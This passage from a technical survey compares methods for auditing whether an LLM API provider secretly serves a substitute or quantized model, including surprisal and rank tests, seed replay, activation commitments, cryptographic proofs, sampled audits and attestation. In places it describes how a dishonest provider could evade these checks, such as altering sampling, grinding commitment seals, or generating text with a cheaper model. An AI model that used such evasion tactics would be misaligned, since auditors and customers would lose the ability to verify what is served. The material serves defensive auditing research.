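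Sending more requests didn't improve detection for long responses from the developer's platform. Power stayed at or below 7 percent at every sample size up to 400 and every substitution rate up to 25 percent, even though the same model was detectable when another provider served it. The researchers don't explain the difference, but the developer's default settings may have excluded unlikely tokens. The method counts only unusually surprising responses, so a substitute that produces only likely tokens could go undetected. If that is the reason, a dishonest provider could hide a substitute by changing how the substitute samples tokens.

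The researchers also didn't test substitution rates above 25 percent. If a substitute answered every request, the fitted temperature might absorb part of the difference, because the whole batch would shift together. An auditor can cover that case with little extra effort by also counting short answers.

One audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes of scoring on one GPU. Calibration costs much more. For Qwen, the researchers used four responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Doing this for all 19 settings in the long-response test would take about 50 GPU-hours of scoring at the same speed, or roughly $200 at the H100 rental price. The auditor pays this only once per model version and type of request.

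### What each part contributes

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time and recalibrated the threshold each time. When they fixed the temperature at 1 instead of fitting it, the threshold had to be high enough for every legitimate temperature, and power fell to zero in three of the four combinations of model and response length.

The method of fitting the temperature also matters. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, picks the temperature that makes the whole batch most probable, which gives more weight to high-variance responses. It found almost the same temperatures but left more honest responses above 3 when a provider used penalties or a system prompt. On long Qwen responses, this raised the threshold from 5 to 10 and cut the power against the previous release from 69 to 6 percent.

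Limiting the calculation to the 20 most likely tokens had no effect on short responses, but on long Qwen responses it reduced power from 69 to 8 percent. Much of the evidence is in tokens to which the claimed model assigns very low probability, and a top-20 list leaves these tokens out.

Removing the five penalty settings from the calibration raised the highest false-alarm rate on the Qwen endpoints from 3.5 to 26.9 percent for short responses. The 26.9 percent rate came from the developer's own endpoint, which an earlier TokenRhythm study had found to apply a presence penalty of about 1.5. An auditor who left out this common setting would often have wrongly accused the model's developer.

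Even the full set of settings didn't cover every honest provider. One endpoint openly added its own system prompt, and the method flagged it in 79 percent of audits with short responses and 99 percent with long ones. The method is also a poor test for quantization because the legitimate settings include 4-bit weights. With short responses, it flagged endpoints advertising 4-bit weights in at most 1.3 percent of audits.

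### Ranking a response among local samples

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare each response with the claimed model's own responses to the same prompt:

1. The auditor sends 100 ordinary prompts to the suspect endpoint, once each.
2. The auditor generates 100 responses to each prompt with a local copy of the claimed model, using the same settings.
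3. The auditor scores every response. A token's rank is its place in the claimed model's list of possible next tokens, starting from the most likely, and a response's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks.
4. For each prompt, the auditor finds the fraction of local responses that score lower than the suspect's response, breaking ties at random.
5. The auditor tests whether the 100 fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

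A three-token response with ranks 1, 1 and 4 scores (0 + 0 + 1.39) / 3, or 0.46. If 70 of the 100 local responses score lower, the fraction is 0.70. When the endpoint serves the claimed model under the same settings, its response is another draw from the same distribution as the local ones, so every fraction is equally likely. A substitute that often picks tokens that are unlikely under the claimed model will produce too many high fractions.

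The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises test. With the n fractions sorted from lowest to highest as r₁ to rₙ, the statistic is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ[(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]².

Four evenly spread fractions (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give the lowest possible value, 0.02. Fractions of 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.43. For a 5 percent false-alarm rate in a large sample, the auditor flags the endpoint if the statistic is above about 0.46.

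The prompts look like normal traffic because they come from real conversations and the auditor never repeats one. Most of the work is local, since 100 requests to the endpoint require 10,000 responses from the auditor's copy of the model.

Zhu and colleagues tested how well this method detects quantized copies. They varied the share of requests that the copy answered from 0 to 100 percent and averaged the power over that range. A test that could not distinguish the copies from the original would average about 0.05, its false-alarm rate.

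| Claimed model | 4-bit copy, rank test | 4-bit copy, Model Equality Testing | 8-bit copy, rank test | 8-bit copy, Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The rank test detected 4-bit copies better than Model Equality Testing did, although the difference for Llama was small. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies.

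The rank test can also be less sensitive to trivial differences in formatting. Model Equality Testing flagged Hugging Face's endpoint for Mistral 7B in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in 19 percent. The endpoint omitted the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character relative to the reference. After the researchers restored the space, Model Equality Testing flagged the endpoint in only 21 percent of trials.

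### Why the calibration rule matters

In *API-TAIL*'s comparison on short responses, the rank test and Model Equality Testing both had zero power to detect 10 percent substitution with 200 requests. This result depends heavily on the paper's thresholds. For every method, an endpoint failed only if its result was more extreme than 95 percent of honest results under every legitimate setting.

This rule greatly weakens a test that reacts to any change in the distribution. In the colour example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 moves the average surprisal by 0.21 nats, while 10 percent substitution moves it by 0.02. A threshold that allows for the temperature change will therefore miss the substitution. API-TAIL avoids much of this problem because it fits the temperature before counting.

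TokenRhythm adapted both rival tests and gave Model Equality Testing only two responses per prompt. But in a separate check on Qwen with ten responses per prompt, as in the original method, Model Equality Testing also had zero power, even at 25 percent substitution.

The original thresholds, by contrast, can flag honest providers, because they assume that the provider's settings match the auditor's. *AgentProv* reports that when only the system prompt changed, the rank test wrongly flagged 8 of 15 cases and Model Equality Testing flagged 10. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested services that run coding agents and found that the rank test's false-alarm rate was significantly above 5 percent in all 13 experiments with open-weight models. For one Qwen model, the test flagged every honest service that had switched reasoning off.

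Lu and colleagues instead compare the suspect service with each permitted setting separately and flag it only if no setting fits, which can preserve more statistical power. With this rule, a similar rank test perfectly separated honest services from even the hardest substitute to detect for two Qwen models, but did no better than chance for Devstral, a Mistral coding model. Those substitutes answered every request, so the results don't show how the rule would perform if a substitute answered only 10 percent of them. The auditor also has to generate local responses under every permitted setting.

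The original rank test is reasonable if the auditor knows the full prompt and the endpoint follows the auditor's temperature and other settings. If the settings are unknown, API-TAIL is safer.

### Repeating the provider's random draws

An auditor can detect much smaller changes by removing the randomness. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) do this in *DiFR* by reusing the provider's random seed, the number from which software generates its random draws. Their main method, Token-DiFR, works with a common way of choosing tokens. The software adds a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to the model's raw score for each token, called a logit, and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone with the same logits and seed will pick the same token.

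Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed produces the random numbers 0.2 for "blue", 1.5 for "green" and 0.1 for "red". With the logarithms of the claimed model's probabilities as logits, the totals are −0.31, 0.30 and −2.20, so the answer should be "green". The gap is 0.61 if the provider returned "blue" and 2.50 if it returned "red".

Karvonen and colleagues' method feeds the provider's finished response to the claimed model in one pass. At each position, the auditor checks which token should have come next, given the text the provider returned, so one early disagreement doesn't cause later ones. Generating the whole response again would be a bad test, because a rounding difference can change one token and then everything after it. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of a Qwen model at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs.

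The simplest score is the share of tokens that don't match. In most of the honest setups the researchers tested, at least 97 percent of tokens matched, compared with 92 or 93 percent for 4-bit copies. But counting mismatches treats a near tie like a serious error, so the researchers average the gaps instead, capping very large ones.

Other experiments support using the gap. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that when a server batches requests differently, most token changes are swaps among the leading candidates. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) compared ways of running the same model at temperature zero and found that outputs diverged only where the top two logits were at most 0.375 apart. A large gap is therefore much stronger evidence of a real change than a small gap is.

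Karvonen and colleagues tested three Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. For the hardest of them, a mixture-of-experts Qwen model, 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC of 0.9993, averaged over all false-alarm rates. Counting only rates below 1 percent, the AUC was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000 tokens. A smaller change, storing the model's working memory in 8 bits, took several thousand tokens to detect.

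The seed also makes cheating harder. The researchers adjusted the temperature of quantized copies until their average surprisal matched the original's. A test based on average surprisal then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR remained accurate.

### What the provider has to disclose

To check ordinary responses, the auditor needs each request's seed, temperature and any limits on which tokens the software may draw. The provider also has to disclose how its software turns the seed into random numbers. This is easy if the provider uses vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, because the code is public. A provider with its own software would have to share the relevant code or offer a standard mode.

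At temperature zero, the provider should always return the token with the highest logit, so the auditor doesn't need a seed or any details of the random draws and can test any endpoint that accepts this setting. The auditor still needs the exact prompt format. A dishonest provider could evade the test by running the claimed model at temperature zero and a cheaper one for all other requests.

In November 2025, the researchers tested five providers of Llama 3.1 8B with this version, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results fell between those of a 16-bit copy and a copy with 8-bit working memory, close to what it advertised. SiliconFlow's results matched the 8-bit weights it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

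A third version, Activation-DiFR, requires more work from the provider but far less text. The provider records some of the model's internal activity for each token, compresses it and sends it with the response. The auditor runs the same text through the claimed model, without needing the seed, and compares the results. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999. But this version can't show that the model wrote the text, because a provider could take text from anywhere and run it through the claimed model afterwards.

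Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a server in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or replaces them. It probably causes few problems at temperature zero. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) reports that 94.0 percent of 2,700 outputs produced with speculative decoding were identical to those produced without it, and the rest diverged only where the top tokens were nearly tied. At higher temperatures, the provider would also have to record whether the main model accepted or replaced each drafted token, and the auditor would need a copy of the small model.

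## Cheap checks that need the provider's help

With DiFR, the provider shares its random seeds, but the auditor still has to run the claimed model. A provider that keeps more detailed records can take over most of that work. In the schemes below, the auditor's work ranges from running one pass of the claimed model to only checking a digital signature.

Most of these checks use activations, the numbers a model calculates in each layer while producing its answer. Only the party running the model has these numbers, so a relay that sells a closed model can't produce records of them itself. The developer would have to create the records, and the relay would have to pass them on.

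### One pass of the claimed model

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, have the provider store a compact summary of its activations:

1. Once every 32 tokens, the provider finds the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer.
2. The provider compresses their positions and values into 258 bytes and stores these with the response.
3. The auditor feeds the finished text to the claimed model in one pass and finds the 128 largest activations at the same points.
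4. The auditor compares the two sets of values and rejects the response if they differ too much.

The provider compresses the values by fitting a polynomial through them and storing its coefficients. For example, a value of 5 at position 3 and a value of 13 at position 7 both lie on the line y = 2x − 1. The provider can store just the 2 and the −1, because the auditor already knows the positions from running the model. Whole-number arithmetic avoids rounding errors. A polynomial through 128 points has 128 coefficients of 2 bytes each. Storing every last-layer activation of Llama 3.1 8B would take about 1,000 times as much space.

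Ong and colleagues use the largest activations because rounding affects small ones most. A computer stores each number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives the remaining digits. The auditor rejects a response if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas are too far apart on average. Honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Adding a hidden system prompt produced at least 67, and using a different model at least 125, so the test made no errors in these experiments. Checking Llama 2 13B took 81 milliseconds, and the provider's extra work took 0.26 milliseconds per token.

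The margin between the 8-bit and 16-bit versions was small, so the test may miss quantization. As with Activation-DiFR, a provider could also save money by having a cheaper model write the text and then running the claimed model over it to produce genuine activations, because scoring text costs less than generating it. The pass that produces the activations also gives the probability of every token, so the auditor can measure the text's surprisal with almost no extra computation. This is a partial defence because it could expose text that the claimed model was unlikely to write.

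### A small network in place of the model

An auditor doesn't need to run the claimed model if someone trains a small network to recognise that model's activations. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an early scheme of this kind for marketplaces where customers rent computing power from many small providers. The company that runs the marketplace trains the network in less than an hour and a half on one GPU.

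The company trains two networks together. The provider runs the first on the claimed model's activations for the prompt and returns the result, which is about 4 KB. The customer runs the second on that result to predict a label, and separately calculates the correct label from the prompt. The labels should match only if the activations came from the claimed model, because the company trained the networks only on that model's activations.

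In the simplest version, the provider could also calculate the correct label and then, without running any language model, search for a result that produced it. This attack worked 99.9 percent of the time. The researchers therefore made the label depend on a secret that the company gives to the customer, while the provider receives only an encoded form.

The company has to change the secret regularly, because a provider can learn to fake the results. After roughly 400 to 600 prompts under one secret, a provider could train an adapter that makes a small model's activations pass about half the time. A provider could also pose as a customer and collect secrets along with their encoded forms. With 200,000 such pairs, it could work out 12 to 40 percent of new secrets, depending on the claimed model. The company should retrain the networks by then, which allows 80 to 120 million prompts between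 trainings at 400 to 600 prompts per secret.

In tests on five claimed models with 13 to 70 billion parameters, the false-alarm rate was 3.0 to 4.4 percent per prompt, and the check missed at most 2.4 percent of substitutes. The check took the customer less than a hundredth of a second. However, every substitute had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the results don't show whether the method can detect a quantized copy. The activations also come only from the prompt, so a provider might process the prompt with the claimed model and write the answer with a cheaper one. Customers have to trust the marketplace company, which knows the secrets and earns money from the providers' sales.

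### Recomputing a few numbers

Other schemes have the auditor recompute only a few of the model's activations. They rely on a commitment, a short code that the provider calculates from its data and sends to the auditor. The provider can later reveal any entry and prove that it was in the committed data, but can't change it.

In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to the activations of every layer, and the auditor then picks some entries to check. The provider reveals each entry and the inputs used to calculate it. The auditor repeats the calculation with the model's weights, allowing for rounding. Suppose an activation should be 0.5 times one input plus 0.25 times another. If the provider committed to inputs of 2 and 4 and an output of 3, the auditor can tell, without running the rest of the model, that the output should have been 2.

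Llama 2 13B took 10.165 seconds to generate a response. The provider's extra work took 98.6 milliseconds, or 0.97 percent of that time, and the auditor's took 12 milliseconds, or 0.12 percent, without a GPU. But the auditor's work is about 15 percent of the single pass that TOPLOC needs.

Baser and colleagues report that their method detected 96.0 percent of attacks and TOPLOC 82.6 percent. TOPLOC examines only the last layer, and they designed some of the attacks to leave that layer almost unchanged. Their method checks a sample of layers, mainly those that most affect the output. A provider that knew this could cheat in the other layers, so the auditor should sometimes choose layers at random. The method also needs a trusted party to create its public parameters from secret numbers and then delete those numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs.

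*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a similar check for Llama 2 7B, in which the provider reveals the activations along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.44 milliseconds. The auditor needs only a commitment to the weights, but the provider has to send about 1.7 MB. The scheme is secure only if honest and dishonest computations are statistically distinguishable, which is a weaker basis for security than cryptography.

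### Proving the whole computation

A full cryptographic proof covers every step of the calculation, and the auditor can check it without the model. The provider does most of the computing. zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) produces zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing about the weights. For Llama 2 13B and a text of 2,048 tokens, a proof took 803 seconds to create and 3.95 seconds to check. The provider also needed 986 seconds to commit to the weights, a step done only once. The TOPLOC paper mislabels these figures as 986 seconds to create a proof and 803 to check it, which makes the auditor's work look about 200 times greater than it was.

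Proofs have since become much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) produced a proof for a 4,096-token text from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Checking it took 19 seconds on one processor core. Creating a proof still took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covered, and the proof was about 140 MB, compared with 188 KB for zkLLM. Sable's proofs also leak information about the weights. About 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so the system suits only open-weight models.

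Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. It handles Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion parameters. When it works on 24 texts of 1,024 tokens at once on one H100, it proves about 111 tokens per second, or one text every nine seconds. By default, each proof covers the choice of only one token, while a Sable proof covers the whole reply.

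These systems all need exact whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary rounding differs between machines. The provider must therefore serve a converted version of the model, which may behave differently. In Solberg's tests, the converted Qwen2.5-32B's most likely next token matched the original's in 86.3 percent of positions. For two newer Qwen models, though, the converted versions' scores on standard knowledge and mathematics tests stayed within 1.7 percentage points of those of the original versions.

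A proof shows only that the provider used the weights it committed to. If the model is open-weight, the auditor can recalculate the commitment from the public files. Otherwise, the auditor has to trust the developer about which model the commitment belongs to.

### Proving a random sample of requests

A provider can reduce the cost by proving only some requests. Suppose it alters 1 percent of requests and the auditor checks 300 at random. The probability that all 300 are unaltered is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the auditor catches at least one altered request with probability

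1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

The result doesn't depend on how many requests the provider serves, but the provider must not know which ones the auditor will check. When the provider commits to a record of every response, as in TOPLOC, the auditor can choose from real traffic after the provider has answered. The auditor also has to sample requests from the customers who might be affected. If a provider cheats only one customer, who sends 0.1 percent of requests, 300 checks spread over the whole service would miss the cheating about three times in four.

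The formula also assumes that a check always detects an altered request. If it does so with probability d, and the provider alters a fraction α of requests, the probability of catching at least one in n checks becomes

1 − (1 − αd)ⁿ.

If α is 1 percent and d is one half, 300 checks have only a 78 percent chance of catching cheating. False alarms also add up, as they do in monitoring. If each check has a 1 percent false-alarm rate, a single flag in 300 checks is no evidence of cheating.

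*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around such checks. The provider first commits to a full-precision copy of the claimed model and, for every request, to the scores that the model gave to possible tokens. The auditor sends requests that look like a customer's, then asks for a proof once the answers arrive. To produce the proof, the provider recalculates each response with the full-precision copy, forcing it to choose the same tokens. The proof shows how far apart the original and recalculated probabilities are at each token, measured by total variation distance.

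A few large differences are enough to reveal a change. The table shows how often the distance was above 0.1 and how many requests the auditor would flag with a threshold set for a false-alarm rate of at most 0.001 percent.

| Claimed model | What the provider ran | Tokens with a distance above 0.1 | Requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 16-bit copy (honest) | 0.017% | Under 0.001% |
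| Llama 3 70B | 8-bit copy | 1.7% | 5.3–9.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | 11% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16-bit copy (honest) | 0.17% | Under 0.001% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8-bit copy | 4.8% | 1.3–3.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | 28% | 96–97% |

The researchers saw no false alarms in their tests and estimated the rate by extrapolating from the most extreme honest responses.

If the provider alters 10 percent of requests and each check detects 1 percent of altered ones, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one. If the provider alters only 1 percent, the auditor needs about 30,000. Guo and colleagues consider only providers that alter at least 10 percent, assuming that a smaller share wouldn't be worth the risk.

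Recording the scores slowed the server by at most 1 percent. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original request, which is practical only for a large provider. For a provider serving a billion requests a day, 3,000 proofs would add less than 0.3 percent to the total computing time, but for one serving 100,000, they would take at least 12 times as long as serving all the requests. The prototype runs the recalculation in a trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor instead of producing cryptographic proofs, so the auditor has to trust the chip's maker.

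### Proving a random sample of layers

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides the computation of a single response into chunks and has the provider prove a few of them. The provider first commits to ("seals") the activations at every boundary between chunks. The auditor then chooses some chunks at random, and the provider proves that each one turns its committed inputs into its committed outputs. The provider also always proves the first and last chunks, which tie the computation to the prompt and the answer.

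If b of the M remaining chunks are wrong and the auditor chooses s of them, the probability of choosing at least one wrong chunk is

1 − C(M − b, s) / C(M, s),

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s chunks from M. For Llama 2 70B, M was 161 and s was 3. A provider that altered just one chunk would be caught with probability 3/161, or 1.9 percent, and the auditor would need 160 independent audits to reach 95 percent. Skipping computation to save money is riskier. If 80 chunks were wrong, three random choices would include at least one of them 87.5 percent of the time.

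Creating the proof for the 70B model took 1,259 seconds, and checking it without the weights took 46.3 seconds. The model could handle only eight tokens, and running it in whole-number arithmetic took roughly 13 hours, far longer than the proof. On the much smaller TinyLlama, proving seven of 47 chunks took 277 seconds, compared with 1,256 seconds for all 47.

The auditor has to choose which chunks to check at random, after the provider seals the computation. If software derives the choice from the seal alone, a dishonest provider can keep changing the seal until the choice misses the altered chunks. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, and with three of 161 chunks chosen, the first attempt would nearly always succeed. The auditor should therefore supply a fresh random number after sealing and accept only one seal per request.

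Lim and Yong also combined 12 TinyLlama requests in one proof, which took 182 seconds instead of an estimated 1,188. But all 12 requests share one random choice of chunks, so the auditor can't count them as 12 independent checks.

### Checking a signature from the hardware

Cai and colleagues consider hardware attestation the most robust protection against substitution. When a provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, the auditor only has to check the chip's signature on its record of the software and weights, and compare that record with the expected one.

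The test used Llama 3 8B on one H100. With 64 requests at a time, the server produced 2.9 percent fewer tokens per second. With one request at a time, it produced 15.4 percent fewer, but a commercial provider normally serves many customers at once. The wait for the first token rose by 9 to 16 percent.

The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. The auditor also has to be able to inspect the serving software, because a signed record of unknown software doesn't show what it does. If the model's weights are public, the auditor can calculate the expected record independently. For a closed model, Scher and Thiergart suggest that a regulator could get the expected record from a safety evaluation that is run in the same way.

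The main obstacle is adoption. A customer can't add attestation to an endpoint from outside, and a dishonest provider has no reason to offer it. Even a willing provider may lack the right hardware. Guo and colleagues point out that only certain Nvidia GPUs support this kind of protection, so a provider that runs its models on Google's or Amazon's chips might have to rebuild much of its system.

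## Working out how many samples a check needs and what it will miss

An auditor planning a check needs to work out how many responses to collect and which substitutes the check could miss no matter how many are collected. Both depend on how much a substitute's responses differ from those of the model it replaces, and on how much of that difference remains in the score the auditor calculates.

### What a score leaves out

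Every check reduces responses to something simpler, such as a count of short answers, an average surprisal or a grade. A basic result of information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what such a score can do. Let P and Q be the distributions of the claimed model's and the substitute's responses, and let T be any rule that turns a response into a score. If P_T and Q_T are the resulting distributions of scores, then

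KL(P_T‖Q_T) ≤ KL(P‖Q).

No score calculated from the responses can separate two models better than the full responses can. A score does equally well only if it keeps everything in the responses that helps to tell the models apart. This limit applies to a given set of prompts, so an auditor can still get more evidence by choosing better prompts.

Total variation distance has the same property and is easier to interpret, because no test's power can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than this distance. In the colour example, the claimed model answers "blue", "green" and "red" with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the substitute swaps the probabilities of "green" and "red", so the distance is 0.2. A test that draws one answer and flags the endpoint if it is "red" reaches this limit, with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent and a power of 30 percent.

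If a surrogate gives "green" and "red" the same surprisal, the auditor cannot recover any of this difference from the scores. The surrogate that gave a gap with the wrong sign is less harmful because it gives each colour a different surprisal. Its individual scores still show which colour came up, and that information is lost only when the auditor averages them. An auditor who has trusted responses can therefore compare how often each score occurs instead of averages. This also helps when a change of temperature gives a substitute the same average as the claimed model.

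The choice of score strongly affects a check's power. *API-TAIL* also tested simpler scores, such as plain log-likelihood, with the same set of legitimate settings. Against the main substitutes at 10 percent substitution, these scores had a power of at most 13 percent, compared with 33 to 100 percent for the paper's own score.

### The best test when both distributions are known

An auditor who knows both distributions should use the likelihood-ratio test. It multiplies together, for every answer, the ratio of the two models' probabilities:

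Λ = [P(y₁)/Q(y₁)] × [P(y₂)/Q(y₂)] × … × [P(yₙ)/Q(yₙ)]

The auditor flags the endpoint if Λ falls below a threshold. Neyman and Pearson proved that no other test with the same false-alarm rate has more power (Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas, 2021, *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing*).

Suppose the claimed model answers a probe with A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, while the substitute gives each half the time. Each A multiplies the likelihood ratio Λ by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each B multiplies it by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Twenty As and twenty Bs bring Λ to about 0.03, which favours the substitute by about 33 to 1.

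For a fixed false-alarm rate, the probability of missing the substitute eventually falls at the rate

miss probability ≈ e^(−n × KL(P‖Q)).

Doubling the divergence therefore roughly halves the number of answers needed. The divergence here is 0.082 nats, which gives 28 answers for 90 percent power. That estimate is too low for such a small sample, and a normal approximation gives about 49 at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Tokens in a long text depend on one another, but Radvand and colleagues proved that both error rates of their tests still fall exponentially with the length of the text. They also proved that for some pairs of models, no test can do better.

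An auditor can save requests by updating Λ after each answer and stopping once Λ passes an upper or lower limit. For this probe, reaching the same error rates this way takes about 24 answers on average from an honest endpoint and 27 from the substitute. The auditor has to set the limits in advance.

### When the auditor's distributions are wrong

In practice the auditor has only estimates of P and Q, or surrogates for them. Errors that multiply every log-ratio by the same constant do no harm, because the auditor can rescale the threshold and reach the same decisions. *Universal and Composite Hypothesis Testing via Mismatched Divergence* (2009) therefore suggests building tests from approximations to scaled versions of the true log-ratio. In the colour example, two inaccurate surrogates needed no more tokens than the real models because their log-ratios for "blue", "green" and "red" were 0,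 0.41 and −0.41, which are proportional to the true values of 0, 1.10 and −1.10.

Other errors are expensive. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas studied what happens when the real distribution lies within a small divergence r of the one used in the test. In the worst case, the rate at which errors vanish falls from E to about

E − √(rθ),

where θ depends on the test's two distributions and its threshold. Because a square root rises steeply near zero, even a small mismatch can cost a lot.

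Suppose the auditor flags the endpoint whenever its answers fit the substitute's 50–50 split better than the claimed model's 70–30 split, which happens when the share of A is below about 60.3 percent. If an honest provider's settings lower the true share from 70 to 67 percent, the exponential rate at which the false-alarm probability shrinks drops from 0.021 to 0.010 per answer, so the auditor needs more than twice as many answers to keep false alarms equally rare. If the settings lower the share to 58 percent, collecting more answers increases the chance of flagging the honest provider, from about 67 percent with 55 answers to 93 percent with 1,000.

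A test that compares the endpoint only with the reference still has this problem. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas analysed Hoeffding's test, a close relative of Pearson's chi-squared test, and found it at least as sensitive to a wrong reference as the likelihood-ratio test is. They also found that the tests they studied were more sensitive to wrong distributions than to an adversary tampering with the answers to a similar degree.

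### The inverse-square rule

Pearson's test doesn't require the substitute's distribution, but the auditor has to assume one to plan the sample. Let p be the claimed model's probability for an answer, s the substitute's, and π the fraction of requests that go to the substitute. The endpoint's probability then differs from p by π(s − p). Since the test squares these differences, substitution raises the expected value of χ² by about

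n × π² × Σ (s − p)²/p.

For 90 percent power at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, this increase has to be about 10.5 for a probe with two possible answers and 15.4 for one with five. Solving for n with two answers gives

n ≈ 10.5 / [π² × Σ (s − p)²/p].

For the 70–30 probe, the sum is 0.2²/0.7 + 0.2²/0.3, or 0.19. With full substitution, the auditor needs about 55 answers. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed, since the exact power with 55 answers is about 86 percent, and 60 would be safer. If a quarter of requests go to the substitute, the auditor needs about 880 answers. At 10 percent, the number is about 5,500, because a tenfold cut in π means a hundredfold increase in n.

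These numbers assume that the auditor knows the claimed model's frequencies precisely. With N reference answers, the requirement becomes

1/n + 1/N ≤ 1/(number needed with a perfect reference).

For full substitution, using 1,000 reference answers raises the number needed from the suspect endpoint only from 55 to about 58. For 10 percent substitution, 1,000 reference answers limit the power to about 28 percent, even with unlimited answers from the suspect endpoint, because the error in the reference is almost as large as the change the auditor is looking for. If the samples are equal in size, the auditor needs about 11,000 answers from each endpoint. Log-probabilities from the trusted endpoint help a great deal in this case.

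A better probe can reduce the number of answers needed much more easily. If the claimed model gives A 90 percent of the time instead of 70, and the substitute still gives A half the time, detecting 10 percent substitution takes about 590 answers instead of 5,500.

In these formulas, the sample size is the number of independent answers, which usually means the number of separate requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* notes that a string of 16 random digits is not 16 independent tests, since each digit depends on the ones before it. Repeating a request at temperature zero adds almost no information. Fang and colleagues send up to ten factual questions in one request. They assume that under partial substitution the whole request goes to the same model, so their test for it treats each batch of questions as one observation.

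### Looking for extreme responses

An average is a poor way to detect a substitute model that writes only a few of the responses. If the substitute writes one response in 100, the average moves by only a hundredth of the gap between the two models' averages, while the other 99 responses add their usual random variation. An auditor can instead look for individual responses that the claimed model would almost never write.

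If a fraction q of the substitute's responses are extreme in this sense, the probability of finding at least one in n requests is at least

1 − (1 − πq)ⁿ.

For 90 percent power, n is about 2.3/(πq), so halving π only doubles the sample. The claimed model must produce such responses very rarely, because each request to an honest endpoint could cause a false alarm. If the claimed model produces them at a rate a, the overall false-alarm rate can be as high as n × a.

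The difference is large in the example of responses made up of 100 colour words. The claimed model's standardized scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the substitute's average 3.9 with a standard deviation of 1.4. If both follow normal distributions, 90 percent power at a 5 percent false-alarm rate takes about the following numbers of requests:

| Requests substituted | 70–30 probe, Pearson's test | 100-word responses, average score | 100-word responses, any extreme score |
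|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,500 | 90 | 30 |
| 5% | 22,000 | 290 | 65 |
| 1% | 550,000 | 6,000 | 400 |

The cutoff for an extreme score rises from 3.0 in the first row to about 3.7 in the last to keep the false-alarm rate at 5 percent. Looking for extreme scores can't help with the 70–30 probe because neither answer is extreme. Even a B is only 1.7 times as likely to come from the substitute as from the model it replaces.

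Real results fall between the two rules. In one analysis of commercial models in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, about 8 requests were enough to tell the typical pair of models apart at 40 percent substitution, 16 at 20 percent, 32 at 10 percent and 64 at 5 percent, as the rule for extreme responses predicts. But a very low false-alarm rate is hard to confirm, because the auditor needs about 60 trusted responses for every request planned. With 1,000 trusted responses, the audit can include only 16 requests. When the researchers set the cutoff from 1,000 responses, the false-alarm rate on one probe was 9 to 14 percent.

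They therefore used a fixed cutoff for their large simulated audits. Some honest responses also pass this cutoff, so the inverse-square rule applies again. With 80 requests, this version detected 30 percent substitution 85 percent of the time, 20 percent substitution 67 percent of the time and 10 percent substitution 30 percent of the time. These are averages over the 218 of 272 model pairs that a preliminary check had found distinct enough.

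*API-TAIL* also allows for some honest responses crossing its cutoff. When Qwen3.6-27B from another provider replaced Qwen3.8-27B on short responses, the power was 40 percent in an audit of 100 requests with 25 percent substituted, 33 percent in one of 200 with 10 percent substituted, and 17 percent in one of 400 with 5 percent substituted. Each audit contained about 20 to 25 substituted responses on average. The power fell because the larger audits contained more honest responses, so the auditor had to allow for more of them crossing the cutoff. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose responses stood out much more, the power was at least 96 percent in all three audits.

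A calculated sample size is best treated as a minimum. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* planned audits for 90 percent power at 30 percent substitution, estimating each rate from about 33 responses per pair. The audits averaged 73 percent power, and only 18 percent of the pairs reached the target. An auditor should estimate the rates from a larger pilot and measure the power on separate responses before relying on the result.

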